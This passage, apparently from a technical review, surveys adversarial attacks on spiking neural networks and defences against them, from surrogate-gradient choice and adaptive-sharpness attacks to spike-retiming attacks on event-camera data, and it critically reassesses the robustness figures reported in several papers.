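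PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a factor of 0.0013 would do no harm by itself, but the factors multiply. If a gradient passes through 16 neurons all at 0.6, ignoring the weights, the width of 0.1 shrinks it to about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The width of 0.5 leaves about 0.00016. Some surrogates can reach zero even sooner. A rectangular surrogate is constant near the threshold and exactly zero beyond a set distance, so a single neuron can block the gradient. The attacker's choice of surrogate can therefore determine whether PGD gets a nonzero gradient.

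### Early claims of built-in robustness

Saima Sharmin and colleagues published two influential early studies, in 2019 and 2020, the second titled "Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks". According to *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, by Bu, Ding and colleagues, this line of work credited spiking networks with extra robustness because leaky neurons gradually forget past input, binary spikes discard small differences, and Poisson coding adds noise. In small VGG5 networks, leaky neurons had also seemed more robust than neurons without a leak.

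Sharmin and colleagues attacked their networks with gradients from backpropagation through time, and found this more effective than building the adversarial examples on an ordinary network with the same weights. However, some properties that might make a spiking network robust also make it hard to attack with gradients. For example, discarding small differences makes the true gradient zero. A failed attack could therefore mean either that the network resists small changes or that the surrogate gradient points in a poor direction.

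### Attacking through the firing rate

In 2023, Bu and colleagues looked for a better attack direction by testing what information the spikes carry. They randomly shuffled the order of each neuron's spikes, which destroys their timing but keeps their number. On CIFAR-10, shuffling lowered the accuracy of networks trained with surrogate gradients by less than one percentage point, so the networks evidently relied on how often neurons fired and hardly at all on when.

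This suggested that an attack could ignore the individual time steps. Bu and colleagues' rate-gradient approximation (RGA) averages each neuron's input and output over time and backpropagates once through the averages. This requires the slope of the curve relating a neuron's average input to its firing rate. For a LIF neuron with constant input, the true curve is a staircase, so RGA replaces it with two straight lines. With λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, their settings give a slope of 0.2 for inputs between 0 and 0.5, and 0.6 for inputs between 0.5 and 2. The neuron in the earlier example, with an input of 0.6, has a true slope of zero, but the attack assigns it a slope of 0.6.

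The tests of RGA were mainly on networks with no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, FGSM fooled a ResNet-17 on 84.2% of images using standard surrogate gradients and 92.9% using RGA. Five-step PGD succeeded more than 99.9% of the time with either kind of gradient.

Bu and colleagues then revisited the claim about leaky neurons by training six VGG-11 spiking networks with leak factors from 0.5 to 1 and comparing them with an ordinary network of the same architecture. Under FGSM, the spiking networks' error rates were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the ordinary network's when the attack used standard surrogates, but always higher when it used RGA. This undermines the idea that the leak itself protects a network, at least for this architecture under a single-step attack.

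A Poisson-coded network withstood the attacks much better than the directly coded ones, but its robustness is harder to judge. Standard PGD fooled it on only 51.9% of images, while single-step FGSM fooled it on 55.0%, and the single-step attack also did better when both used RGA. By the checklist of Carlini and colleagues, the iterated attack had probably got stuck. Bu and colleagues could also strengthen the single-step attack by running the network for twice as many time steps while computing the gradient, which averages out some of the noise. The network was therefore probably less robust than any of these attacks showed.

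### Choosing the surrogate as part of the attack

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate gradient will work can try several. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) call this an ensemble attack, which other researchers had already used in 2024. The tester runs PGD separately with surrogates of different shapes and widths, and counts an image as robust only if every run fails. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues warned that the more common practice of attacking with the surrogate used in training could give a false sense of security.

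In their own tests on TinyImageNet, a data set of small photographs, the ensemble was also stronger than RGA. One of their networks kept 15.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD with RGA at a budget of 4/255, and 9.2% with the ensemble. Even FGSM with the ensemble was stronger than ten-step PGD with RGA, leaving 14.7% accuracy. However, each extra surrogate requires another full attack.

Lun and colleagues tried to derive a suitable surrogate from the network under attack. They pointed out that an attacker may have a trained network's weights without knowing the surrogate used in training, which isn't needed to run the network. Their potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) is a Gaussian whose width equals the standard deviation of the membrane potentials.

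They then moved its peak half a width above the threshold. Most neurons are below the threshold most of the time, so a centred curve gives most of the gradient to neurons on that side. With a width of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, a centred curve gives 0.58 at potentials of both 0.6 and 1.4. After the shift, it gives 0.34 at 0.6 and 0.76 at 1.4, which compensates for the smaller number of neurons above the threshold.

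Lun and colleagues also measured how much the choice of surrogate matters. They trained a spiking ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a rectangular surrogate, then attacked it with FGSM at 8/255, varying only the surrogate used in the attack.

| Surrogate in the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| rectangular, half the training width | 27.20% |
| triangular | 41.29% |
| rectangular, as in training | 52.36% |
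| rectangular, twice the training width | 64.13% |
| arctangent | 68.56% |
| PDSG | 79.56% |

The network, images and budget were the same in every row. A tester who used the training surrogate would have missed a large share of the adversarial examples that a single step could find.

The effect was just as large on an adversarially trained network. PGD at 8/255 succeeded 28.23% of the time with the training surrogate, 46.50% with RGA and 62.16% with PDSG. These rates evidently exclude images the network already misclassified, so with a clean accuracy of 90.65%, they correspond to a robust accuracy of about 65% with the training surrogate and 34% with PDSG. HART, a 2023 attack that combines firing rates with timing, did better than PDSG on an undefended CIFAR-100 network at 2/255, succeeding 86.95% of the time compared with 78.50%.

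### A separate surrogate for every neuron

PDSG still gives many neurons the same surrogate width. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the surrogate for each neuron, time step and image during the attack. It also replaces PGD's step rule.

They started by measuring how badly a surrogate suppresses the gradient of a given neuron. If the neuron's potential is a distance d from the threshold, the measure is the share of the surrogate's total area that lies closer to the threshold than d:

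G(d) = ∫ g(x) dx, from x = −d to x = d

where x is the distance from the threshold, with a sign. At d = 0.4, a Gaussian of width 0.1 gives G = 0.9999 and one of width 0.5 gives 0.58. A value near 1 means that almost no gradient is left.

The sharpness α of a surrogate is inversely proportional to its width. Wang and colleagues wanted the sharpest surrogate that keeps the average of G below a chosen limit A. They proved that this average stays below A if α is at most ω divided by the neuron's average distance from the threshold, where ω depends only on A and the shape of the surrogate. This holds because G rises ever more slowly as the distance d grows, so its average cannot exceed its value at the average distance.

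One step of the complete attack on an image x runs as follows.

1. Run the network on x and record each neuron's distance d from the threshold at every time step.
2. Update two running averages for each of these, one of the distance and one of how much it varies: M ← 0.9·M + 0.1·d and D ← 0.9·D + 0.1·|d − M|.
3. Set the sharpness to α = ω / (M + 1.5·D).
4. Backpropagate with these surrogates to obtain the gradient h with respect to the image.
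5. Update m ← 0.5·m + h/‖h‖₁ and v ← 0.8·v + h²/‖h²‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and h² squares each entry.
6. Multiply m/√v by the step size η, and clip every entry to between −η and η.
7. Add the result to x and project back into the ℓ∞ ball.

Steps 1 to 3 are the adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG), and steps 5 to 7 are stable adaptive PGD (SA-PGD). The step size η follows Auto-PGD's halving rule.

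The default surrogate is an arctangent curve, g(x) = α / (2·[1 + (παx/2)²]). With A = 0.87, ω is about 3.07. A neuron that stays 0.4 from its threshold then gets a sharpness α of 7.7 and a derivative of 0.16, while one that stays 0.05 away gets a sharpness of 61 and a derivative of 1.26. The second neuron is eight times as close to its threshold, and its derivative is eight times as large. The derivative would be 2,600 times as large with the narrow Gaussian and 1.4 times as large with the wide one.

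SA-PGD deals with the errors that remain in the gradient. Ordinary PGD moves every pixel by a full step, even if the sign of its gradient keeps changing. In SA-PGD, m averages the recent gradients with their signs, while v averages their squares. Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient is always +c and another's alternates between +c and −c. Eventually, m settles at 2c for the first pixel and alternates between about +0.67c and −0.67c for the second, while v is the same for both. The alternating pixel therefore moves only a third as far at each step, unless clipping limits the first pixel's step.

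### Results by training method

Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of adversarial training for spiking networks, all with five-step PGD at 8/255 and the training surrogate.

- Standard adversarial training uses the PGD examples alone.
- Regularised adversarial training (RAT) adds a penalty on the weights that limits how much each layer can amplify a change.
- Sparsity regularisation adds a penalty that encourages sparse gradients.
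- TRADES, a method from ordinary image networks, balances accuracy on clean images against changes in the prediction under attack.

The third data set, CIFAR10-DVS, contains event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives success rates for attacks with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. "Standard" means that the attack uses the surrogate gradient from training.

| Data set and training | Clean accuracy | Standard, Auto-PGD | Standard, SA-PGD | ASSG, Auto-PGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
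|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 78.69% | 75.38% | 75.11% | 84.06% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10, RAT | 80.03% | 70.81% | 70.99% | 81.49% | 86.44% |
| CIFAR-10, sparsity | 77.93% | 60.82% | 60.37% | 73.76% | 77.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.06% | 66.27% | 66.24% | 75.91% | 79.56% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 51.90% | 88.22% | 88.26% | 91.60% | 93.19% |
| CIFAR-100, RAT | 55.38% | 83.33% | 83.26% | 87.73% | 89.64% |
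| CIFAR-100, sparsity | 52.11% | 82.84% | 82.73% | 86.18% | 87.68% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.08% | 84.27% | 84.15% | 87.57% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, standard | 79.70% | 36.10% | 35.40% | 47.00% | 49.10% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, RAT | 82.50% | 35.20% | 34.30% | 42.50% | 44.60% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, sparsity | 79.40% | 36.30% | 35.60% | 42.50% | 43.60% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, TRADES | 76.60% | 34.20% | 33.90% | 36.20% | 36.80% |

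The new step rule made almost no difference with the standard surrogate gradient, but with ASSG it added between 3.2 and 5.0 points on CIFAR-10. A better optimiser therefore seems to help only when the gradient approximation is good enough.

Much of the gain came from replacing the training surrogate with a better fixed one. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, SA-PGD succeeded 75.11% of the time with the training surrogate and 84.04% with an arctangent surrogate that used one well-chosen sharpness for all neurons. Adapting the sharpness to each neuron raised this to 88.44%, so the fixed arctangent surrogate accounted for two thirds of the total improvement.

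### Was robustness "significantly overestimated"?

Wang and colleagues concluded that earlier work had "significantly overestimated" the robustness of spiking networks. Converting their attack success rates to robust accuracy would help in judging this claim, but the paper doesn't define the denominator of those rates. All the figures for CIFAR10-DVS are whole tenths of a percent, which suggests that they are percentages of the full test set, including images that the network got wrong before the attack. If so, robust accuracy is 100% minus the success rate.

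On this reading, replacing the standard surrogate and Auto-PGD with the full new attack removed between 39% and 54% of the measured robustness on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy fell from 24.6% to 11.6% for standard adversarial training, from 29.2% to 13.6% for RAT, from 39.2% to 23.0% for sparsity regularisation and from 33.7% to 20.4% for TRADES. If the success rates covered only correctly classified images, these accuracies would be lower but the proportional losses would be the same. The claim therefore holds for CIFAR-10. The usual tests of spiking defences were also weaker than this baseline, often running PGD for only ten steps.

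The evidence is much weaker for event-camera data. On CIFAR10-DVS, standard adversarial training lost 13 points, but TRADES lost only 2.6.

The clearest case of false robustness involves the parallel spiking neuron, which has no reset, learns its own threshold for each time step, and combines the inputs from all time steps at once. On a CIFAR-10 network of these neurons, Auto-PGD succeeded 78.49% of the time with the training surrogate and 44.71% with HART, whose derivation assumes a particular neuron model. ASSG with SA-PGD succeeded 98.56% of the time. A tester who relied on HART would have reported about 55% robust accuracy for a network whose robust accuracy was at most 1.4%.

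Some of the comparisons favour the new attack. Wang and colleagues reported results for the best value of A they found, but used the original papers' settings for RGA and PDSG. Attackers can tune their attacks, so this doesn't weaken the evidence against the defences, but it makes the ranking of the attacks less certain. RGA and PDSG did worse than the standard surrogate on all four CIFAR-10 networks in these tests, which contradicts the original papers. Wang and colleagues suggested that ten-step tests had favoured attacks that raise the loss quickly at first. That would explain the reversal, but so might RGA and PDSG settings that didn't suit the new networks. The researchers also didn't compare ASSG with an ensemble of surrogates.

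ASSG was not always the strongest attack either. On a CIFAR-10 network with Poisson coding, where each gradient was averaged over ten random draws, HART with SA-PGD succeeded 63.60% of the time and ASSG 62.84%. The success rate against the directly coded network was 88.44%, so Poisson coding still appears to help, though ten draws may be too few to establish that.

The new figures probably still overstate the defences' robustness. The attack's success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000 steps, and the main results used only 100. Wang and colleagues also did not include a gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack, which could have revealed any remaining gradient masking.

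### Moving neurons away from the threshold

Defences have continued to appear. A different group, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, argued that neurons close to their threshold are the main weakness of spiking networks, because a small disturbance can make them fire or stop them from firing. Their method, Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), has two parts. The first is a training penalty for every neuron whose potential u is less than a margin δ from the threshold:

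penalty = average of max(0, δ − |u − θ|)

The second adds random noise to the membrane potential, so that a neuron near the threshold fires with some probability instead of switching abruptly.

The penalty could make a network more robust. If training lowers a neuron's potential from 0.9 to 0.6, with a threshold of 1, an attacker must raise it by 0.4 instead of 0.1 to make the neuron fire. But the change can also make an attack with a narrow surrogate miss the neuron, because the surrogate's derivative nearly vanishes. For a Gaussian of width 0.1, it falls from 2.4 to 0.0013, a factor of about 1,800. Under ASSG it would fall only by a factor of four, matching the increase in distance to the threshold.

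The paper's theoretical argument does not separate these effects. According to this argument, fewer neurons near the threshold mean smaller surrogate gradients, which lower the upper limit on an attack's strength. But the attacker chooses the surrogate, which is not a property of the network, so a smaller surrogate gradient doesn't by itself make the network harder to fool.

The choice of attacks used to test the defence therefore matters. The main results cover FGSM, FGSM with a random start, PGD with 7 to 40 steps, a multi-targeted PGD and Auto-PGD, but not RGA, HART, PDSG, a surrogate ensemble or ASSG. On CIFAR-10, TGO raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 12.93% to 20.11% with standard adversarial training, and from 14.18% to 33.13% with RAT.

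The advantage shrinks as the attack gets longer. This table compares TGO with sparsity regularisation under Auto-PGD on CIFAR-100, both combined with adversarial training.

| Auto-PGD steps | Sparsity regularisation | TGO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.48% | 18.93% |
| 10 | 12.78% | 14.32% |
| 20 | 8.83% | 9.71% |
| 40 | 7.20% | 7.53% |

TGO's lead over the older method fell from 4.5 points after seven steps to 0.3 points after 40, and the multi-targeted attack shows the same pattern. Attacks on spiking networks can keep improving for up to 1,000 steps, so these results do not establish that TGO has any lead.

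The noise is a separate reason for doubt, because it makes the gradient random and accounts for nearly all of TGO's small gain. In an ablation on a CIFAR-100 network with RAT, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 6.9% without TGO, 6.2% with the penalty alone, 9.1% with the noise alone and 9.3% with both. The paper mentions averaging over the noise only for the multi-targeted and Auto-PGD tests, where it used three draws per gradient. Croce and Hein had used 20 for randomised image defences.

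Sparsity regularisation, like TGO, tries to reduce the gradients that an attacker can use, so its results give some idea of what a stronger test of TGO might show. In the CIFAR-10 tests of ASSG, it lost 16 points of robust accuracy, the most of the four methods, but was still the most robust. TGO's robustness may likewise be partly real and partly due to masking.

### Robustness that survives stronger tests

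Schmolli and colleagues tested their own defence more thoroughly. They trained an ordinary network adversarially, removed up to 99% of its weights, and converted the rest into a spiking network, which they trained further on adversarial examples. This avoids most of the computation needed for adversarial training through time and starts the spiking network from weights trained with exact gradients.

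Their main tests used FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD with surrogate ensembles, plus Square Attack, and added RGA on TinyImageNet. PDSG and HART do not appear in the main results, and ASSG came later. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks with 90% of the weights removed. The ordinary network has no surrogates, so Auto-PGD used its normal gradient.

| Attack and budget | Converted spiking network | Ordinary network |
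|---|---|---|
| none | 89.5% | 92.3% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 2/255 | 62.6% | 79.5% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 4/255 | 47.9% | 57.9% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 8/255 | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| Square Attack with 5,000 queries, 8/255 | 36.3% | 32.7% |

The ensemble lowered the spiking network's accuracy much more than Square Attack did, which suggests that the ensemble's gradients were useful. A comparable spiking network trained adversarially from scratch had 8.8% accuracy under Auto-PGD at 8/255, so conversion more than doubled the measured robustness.

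These results show little sign that spikes themselves provide protection. The ordinary network was clearly more robust at the two smaller budgets, and the spiking network was slightly ahead only at the largest. Similarly, under Square Attack the ordinary network was ahead after 500 queries (61.1% against 52.3%) and behind after 5,000. Schmolli and colleagues considered this attack the fairest comparison because it needs no surrogate, but its search may stall more easily when small changes don't affect any spikes.

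The best-supported estimates of robust accuracy for spiking networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are therefore well above zero but below those for ordinary image networks. The four directly trained methods kept between 11.6% and 23.0% accuracy under ASSG with SA-PGD, compared with 44.04% under AutoAttack for the much larger 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. Schmolli and colleagues reached 40.0%, with a clean accuracy of 83.2%, by training the original ordinary network at a budget of 8/255 instead of 2/255. The 40.0% figure comes from ten-step PGD with a surrogate ensemble, and a longer attack would probably lower it.

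## Event streams: changing spikes and their timing, 2020–2026

Most tests of spiking networks have used ordinary images, where an attacker can change a pixel by 8/255. Event cameras produce spikes directly, which makes them a natural input for these networks. But a spike is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change it slightly. Researchers have instead limited how many spikes the attacker may add, remove or move in time, and have replaced parts of PGD to search within those limits.

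### From events to grids

An event camera, also called a dynamic vision sensor (DVS), records brightness changes at each pixel independently instead of taking frames. Each change produces an event, which consists of a time, a pixel position and a polarity that indicates whether the pixel became brighter or darker. Times are accurate to about a microsecond, and an unchanging scene produces no events.

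Networks usually receive these events as a grid. Researchers divide the recording into time bins and count the events of each polarity at each pixel in each bin. With ten time bins, a camera of 128 × 128 pixels gives a grid of 10 × 2 × 128 × 128 = 327,680 entries. An integer grid keeps the counts, while a binary grid records only whether any event occurred. According to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, most neuromorphic chips, which run spiking networks in hardware, accept only binary input.

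Besides CIFAR10-DVS, most of this work uses N-MNIST, which contains MNIST digits recorded by a moving event camera, and DVS-Gesture, which contains 11 classes of hand and arm gestures.

### Norms on a binary grid

Every entry of a binary grid is 0 or 1, so the only possible change has size 1. An ℓ∞ budget below 1 allows no changes, and a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole recording.

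Suppose one pixel spikes in bins 2, 5 and 6 of a ten-bin recording. An attacker could change this in several ways.

| Change | Spikes afterwards | Entries changed | ℓ∞ size | Timing shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move the middle spike to bin 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 bin |
| move the middle spike to bin 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 bins |
| delete the middle spike | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| fill every empty bin | 10 | 7 | 1 | none |

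The ℓ∞ norm is the same in all four rows. The ℓ0 norm, which counts changed entries, separates small changes from large ones but gives the same value for a one-bin shift and a four-bin shift. It also counts a moved spike as two changes, because bin 5 loses a spike and bin 4 gains one. Chamfer distance could measure the shift if researchers treated events as points in space and time, but they would have to decide how many milliseconds equal one pixel.

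Entries in an integer grid can change by larger or smaller amounts, so attackers have used ordinary PGD on these grids, often with a budget of 8/255. But if the grid contains raw counts, adding 8/255 (about 0.03) to an entry gives a fractional count, which no camera could produce.

### Adding and removing spikes

The gradient with respect to a binary grid is real-valued, so an attacker has to turn it into whole spikes. Ling Liang and colleagues did this in 2020 with spike-compatible gradients, made by randomly sampling which entries to change, favouring those with large gradients. Büchel, Lenz and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (2021) that Liang's surrogate gradient often vanished, so the attack then relied on artificially constructed gradients.

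Büchel and colleagues developed SpikeFool to change fewer entries. It adapts SparseFool, an image attack that treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat, finds the shortest step to it, and concentrates that step on a few entries. SpikeFool also rounds the result to whole spikes after every iteration. It enforces a minimum step size because a very small step near the boundary may not change any of the network's spikes. Without this minimum, the attack succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST recordings.

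The table compares SpikeFool with Büchel and colleagues' own implementation of the 2020 attack. The changes are medians.

| Attack | N-MNIST success | Entries changed | DVS-Gesture success | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-compatible gradients | 100% | 865 | 99.8% | 1,346 |
| SpikeFool | 99.5% | 256 | 99.9% | 200 |

SpikeFool needed far fewer changes but was slower, taking about 25 seconds per N-MNIST recording compared with 0.7 seconds.

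Büchel and colleagues also tested SpikeFool on a neuromorphic chip, the Speck2b, which has no time steps and updates its neurons whenever an event arrives. They therefore computed each attack in simulation, with 200 milliseconds of recording divided into 100 bins, and then inserted the new spikes into the original list of events. They ignored deletions, which SpikeFool rarely makes. Of 777 gesture samples, the attack fooled the chip on 88.05% and the simulated network on 93.28%. The successful attacks on the chip added a median of 903 spikes, 9.3% of the original number. The attack worked despite the chip's lower numerical precision and the events it dropped under load, but it still required editing the camera's output.

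A second attack used PGD to create a patch of events that could make the network classify many different recordings as one chosen gesture. On the chip, the patch for "air guitar" succeeded 87.3% of the time, while random patches never did. The patch for "right hand wave" succeeded 89.0% of the time, but random patches also succeeded 76.8% of the time, which means the network's tendency to choose that label accounts for much of the result.

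For adversarial training, Büchel and colleagues used five PGD steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, accumulating the steps as real numbers even though the network works with spikes. They then tested the trained network with SpikeFool, which has no fixed budget and keeps making changes until it succeeds, so improved robustness may appear only in the number of changes it needs. At one training setting, the median number of changes rose from 438 to 1,434, while SpikeFool's success rate barely changed, from 98.19% to 97.65%. Clean accuracy fell from 79.23% to 75.27%.

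### The Sparse Dynamic Attack

The Sparse Dynamic Attack, which Lun and colleagues introduced alongside their potential-dependent surrogate gradient, is more selective about which spikes it changes. Each binary entry can only be flipped, so the attack first discards entries whose gradient suggests that flipping them would help the correct class. It ranks the rest by gradient and selects the top 10, then the top 20 in the next round, and so on.

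A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, so it may not predict the effect of adding or removing a whole spike. The attack therefore flips each selected entry separately, runs the network, and keeps only the flips that bring the network closer to an error. Once the network makes a mistake, a binary search removes as many of the least influential flips as possible while preserving the mistake.

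On CIFAR10-DVS, the attack succeeded on 82% of recordings with fewer than 800 changed entries, or 0.24% of the grid, counting its many empty entries. Later work on the same data set implies that an average recording contains about 104,000 spikes, so 800 changes equal about 0.8% of the spike count. With no limit on changes, the attack always succeeded and needed a median of 303 changes, compared with 491 for SpikeFool. Each test used only 100 recordings, so the 82% is uncertain by several percentage points.

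The results depend heavily on the network and the grid. When Lun and colleagues tested SpikeFool on DVS-Gesture, it succeeded on 69% of recordings with a median of 1,908 changes, compared with 99.9% and 200 changes in the original tests. They attacked a different network and divided each recording into ten bins, whereas the original tests divided 200-millisecond slices into 20.

### Moving spikes without adding any

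Adding or deleting spikes changes how often a pixel fires, which a simple monitor could detect. In *Time Is All It Takes*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can only move existing spikes in time. Each spike keeps its pixel and polarity, and two spikes with the same pixel and polarity can't share a time bin. In the example, the middle spike can move to bin 4 but not to bin 6, which already holds a spike. On an integer grid, the attack moves a bin's entire count as one packet.

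Yu and colleagues set three kinds of budget.

- B∞ limits how many bins any one spike may move.
- B₁ limits the sum of all the shifts.
- B₀ limits how many spikes may move, regardless of distance.

Moving the middle spike from bin 5 to bin 4 uses one unit of each budget. Moving it from bin 5 to bin 9 uses four units of B∞, four of B₁ and one of B₀. Moving all three spikes by one bin each uses one unit of B∞, three of B₁ and three of B₀.

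The attack uses PGD to adjust a set of scores rather than the grid itself. Every spike has one score for each bin it might move to, and all scores start at zero.

1. Convert each spike's scores to probabilities with a softmax.
2. Build a soft grid, in which each spike is spread over several bins according to these probabilities.
3. Build a hard grid by going through the possible moves from most to least probable, accepting each one if its bin is free and the budget allows it.
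4. Run the network on the hard grid, but compute the gradient as if the moves had produced the soft grid.
5. Raise or lower every score by 1, following the sign of its gradient, and keep it between −10 and 10.

Suppose the middle spike may move by at most one bin, and the first step raises its score for bin 4 to 1 and lowers its scores for bins 5 and 6 to −1. The probabilities are then about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The soft grid has 0.79 of a spike in bin 4, while the hard grid has the whole spike there. The soft grid provides a gradient, which moving a whole spike does not. Athalye and colleagues similarly used a smooth approximation in the backward pass to attack image defences.

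The loss also penalises putting more than one expected spike in a bin and exceeding the budget. Yu and colleagues tested how much each part contributes on a binary-grid network called VGGSNN, with a total shift of up to 8,000 bins. The full attack succeeded 98.5% of the time. Optimising on the soft grid alone lowered this to 84.3%, and removing the budget penalty lowered it to 76.6%. Optimising on inputs that already obey the constraints therefore helps.

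### Results and what the budgets allow

These are success rates on DVS-Gesture with binary grids, counting only recordings that the network originally classified correctly.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Each spike by one bin | Total shift of 8,000 | 2,000 spikes moved | 4,000 spikes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.14% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 67.9% | 98.5% |
| VGGSNN | 95.14% | 96.4% | 98.5% | 87.2% | 98.9% |
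| SpikingResformer | 91.67% | 92.1% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 99.2% |

Yu and colleagues highlight success rates of over 90% on DVS-Gesture with fewer than 2% of the spikes moved. By their figures, 4,000 spikes are 2.45% of a recording, so 2,000 are about 1.2%. Among the binary-grid results, only SpikingResformer meets the claim, with a success rate of 90.9%. The other two networks pass 90% only when up to 4,000 spikes can be moved, which is over the 2% limit.

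Even a budget of one bin per spike lets the attacker move every spike in the recording. With roughly 163,000 spikes, the total shift could be 20 times the largest B₁ budget in the table.

Yu and colleagues argue that retiming is realistic because event cameras have timing noise and delays. This is less convincing for bins as wide as theirs. An N-MNIST recording lasts 300 milliseconds, so ten equal bins are 30 milliseconds each. An event near a boundary can change bins with a tiny shift, but others need to move by up to 30 milliseconds, thousands of times the camera's timing resolution.

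Narrower bins made the attack much weaker on binary grids at the same budget. With 4,000 moved spikes, the success rate against VGGSNN fell from 98.9% with ten bins to 13.3% with 40. This is partly because a finer grid merges fewer events and so contains more spikes, which makes 4,000 a smaller share of the total.

Integer grids were also harder to attack. At 4,000 moves, the attack's success rate against VGGSNN was 67.4%, even though each move could shift several events. Yu and colleagues suggest that moving an isolated spike on a binary grid switches features on or off, while networks trained on counts respond more smoothly.

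Comparisons with earlier attacks also depend on how the budget is counted. At a budget of 4,000 on DVS-Gesture, retiming fooled VGGSNN 98.9% of the time and the Sparse Dynamic Attack 85.0%. But moving one spike can change two grid entries, while the older attack changes one entry per unit of budget. If both may change 4,000 entries, retiming can move only 2,000 spikes and succeeds 87.2% of the time, so the two are about level. On ResNet18, with the same adjustment, retiming succeeds 67.9% of the time, well below the older attack's 91.2%. However, retiming keeps all spike counts unchanged, which the older attack cannot do.

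### Adversarial training against retiming

Yu and colleagues kept Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective but replaced the norm ball with a timing budget. To save time, they used the soft grid during the inner search and built the hard grid only at the end. The table shows VGGSNN's accuracy on all DVS-Gesture test recordings. The values for networks without adversarial training are calculated from their clean accuracy and the attack's success rates.

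| Grid | Trained against | Clean | Each spike by one bin | Total shift of 8,000 | 1,000 spikes moved | 4,000 spikes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | nothing | 95.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 42.1% | 1.0% |
| Binary | total shift of 8,000 | 48.3% | 9.4% | 6.3% | 27.8% | 6.3% |
| Integer | nothing | 94.8% | 32.3% | 42.7% | 74.3% | 30.9% |
| Integer | each spike by one bin | 52.1% | 27.1% | 34.7% | 46.9% | 39.2% |
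| Integer | total shift of 8,000 | 68.8% | 40.6% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| Integer | 4,000 spikes moved | 72.2% | 41.0% | 51.4% | 70.5% | 51.4% |

On binary grids, adversarial training cut clean accuracy by about half and gained only a few points against strong attacks. It worked better on integer grids, where the best network gained almost 25 points when the attacker could move 4,000 spikes, but the undefended network was more accurate when the attacker could move only 1,000. Training against an attack that could move each spike by at most one bin lowered accuracy under that same attack.

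The undefended integer network averaged about 46% accuracy across nine timing attacks. Six versions of adversarial training that changed spike values or counts averaged between 43% and 49%, while training against total shift averaged about 55%. Training against added or altered spikes therefore gave little protection against timing attacks. Yu and colleagues reported a larger advantage for timing-based training, but they compared attack success rates among correctly classified recordings, which don't reflect the loss of clean accuracy.

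These robust accuracies are probably too high. For the integer network trained against total shift, accuracy was 40.6% when each spike could move by one bin and 43.4% when it could move by three. An attacker allowed three bins can make every move that an attacker allowed one bin can, so the three-bin search must have missed some successful attacks.

### Changes that one observer cannot see

A system may process the same events at more than one time scale. For example, a safety monitor might count events in wide windows while the main model uses narrower bins. Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* that an attacker can exploit this difference by moving events only within the monitor's windows.

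In the earlier example of a pixel with spikes in bins 2, 5 and 6, a monitor that counts spikes in bins 1–4 and 5–8 would get 1 and 2. If the attacker moves the spike in bin 5 to bin 7, the counts stay the same, so a detector that uses only these counts cannot detect the change. A model that receives the separate bins still gets a different input. The shorter move from bin 5 to bin 4 would change the counts to 2 and 1.

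The main attack, Null, estimates the gain from a move by subtracting the gradient at the old bin from the gradient at the new one. If the gradient is 0.1 at bin 5 and 0.9 at bin 7, the estimated gain from moving from bin 5 to bin 7 is 0.8. Null makes the moves with the highest estimated gains and recomputes the gradient from time to time.

In a comparison of five attacks, Null succeeded on 81.4% of DVS Gesture recordings while leaving the monitor's counts unchanged. None of the other four, which included the attacks of Lun and Yu, succeeded under that condition. They were not designed to meet it, so this result does not show that they are weaker in general. In other experiments in the paper, against the same kind of network, Null succeeded 81.56% and 93.4% of the time when allowed to move up to 10% of the events, but 2.45% of the time under the 4,000-spike budget of Yu and colleagues. In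 the experiment where Null reached 93.4%, random moves succeeded 8.6% of the time.

Non-spiking networks are also vulnerable. At the 10% budget, Null succeeded on 98.67% of recordings with a GRU, an ordinary recurrent network, but on only 34.06% with a spiking residual network. A model that receives only the wide-window counts is immune, because the attack does not change its input.

Dipu and colleagues also built a version of PGD for the same set of moves. It treats the events as continuous quantities and subtracts the average gradient in each window, because the window's total must stay fixed. After each step, it projects the window back to non-negative values with the original total, and a final stage converts these to whole events within the budget. With the same number of gradient computations, this version succeeded 84.50% of the time and Null 81.56%, so the vulnerability doesn't depend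 on Null's search method.

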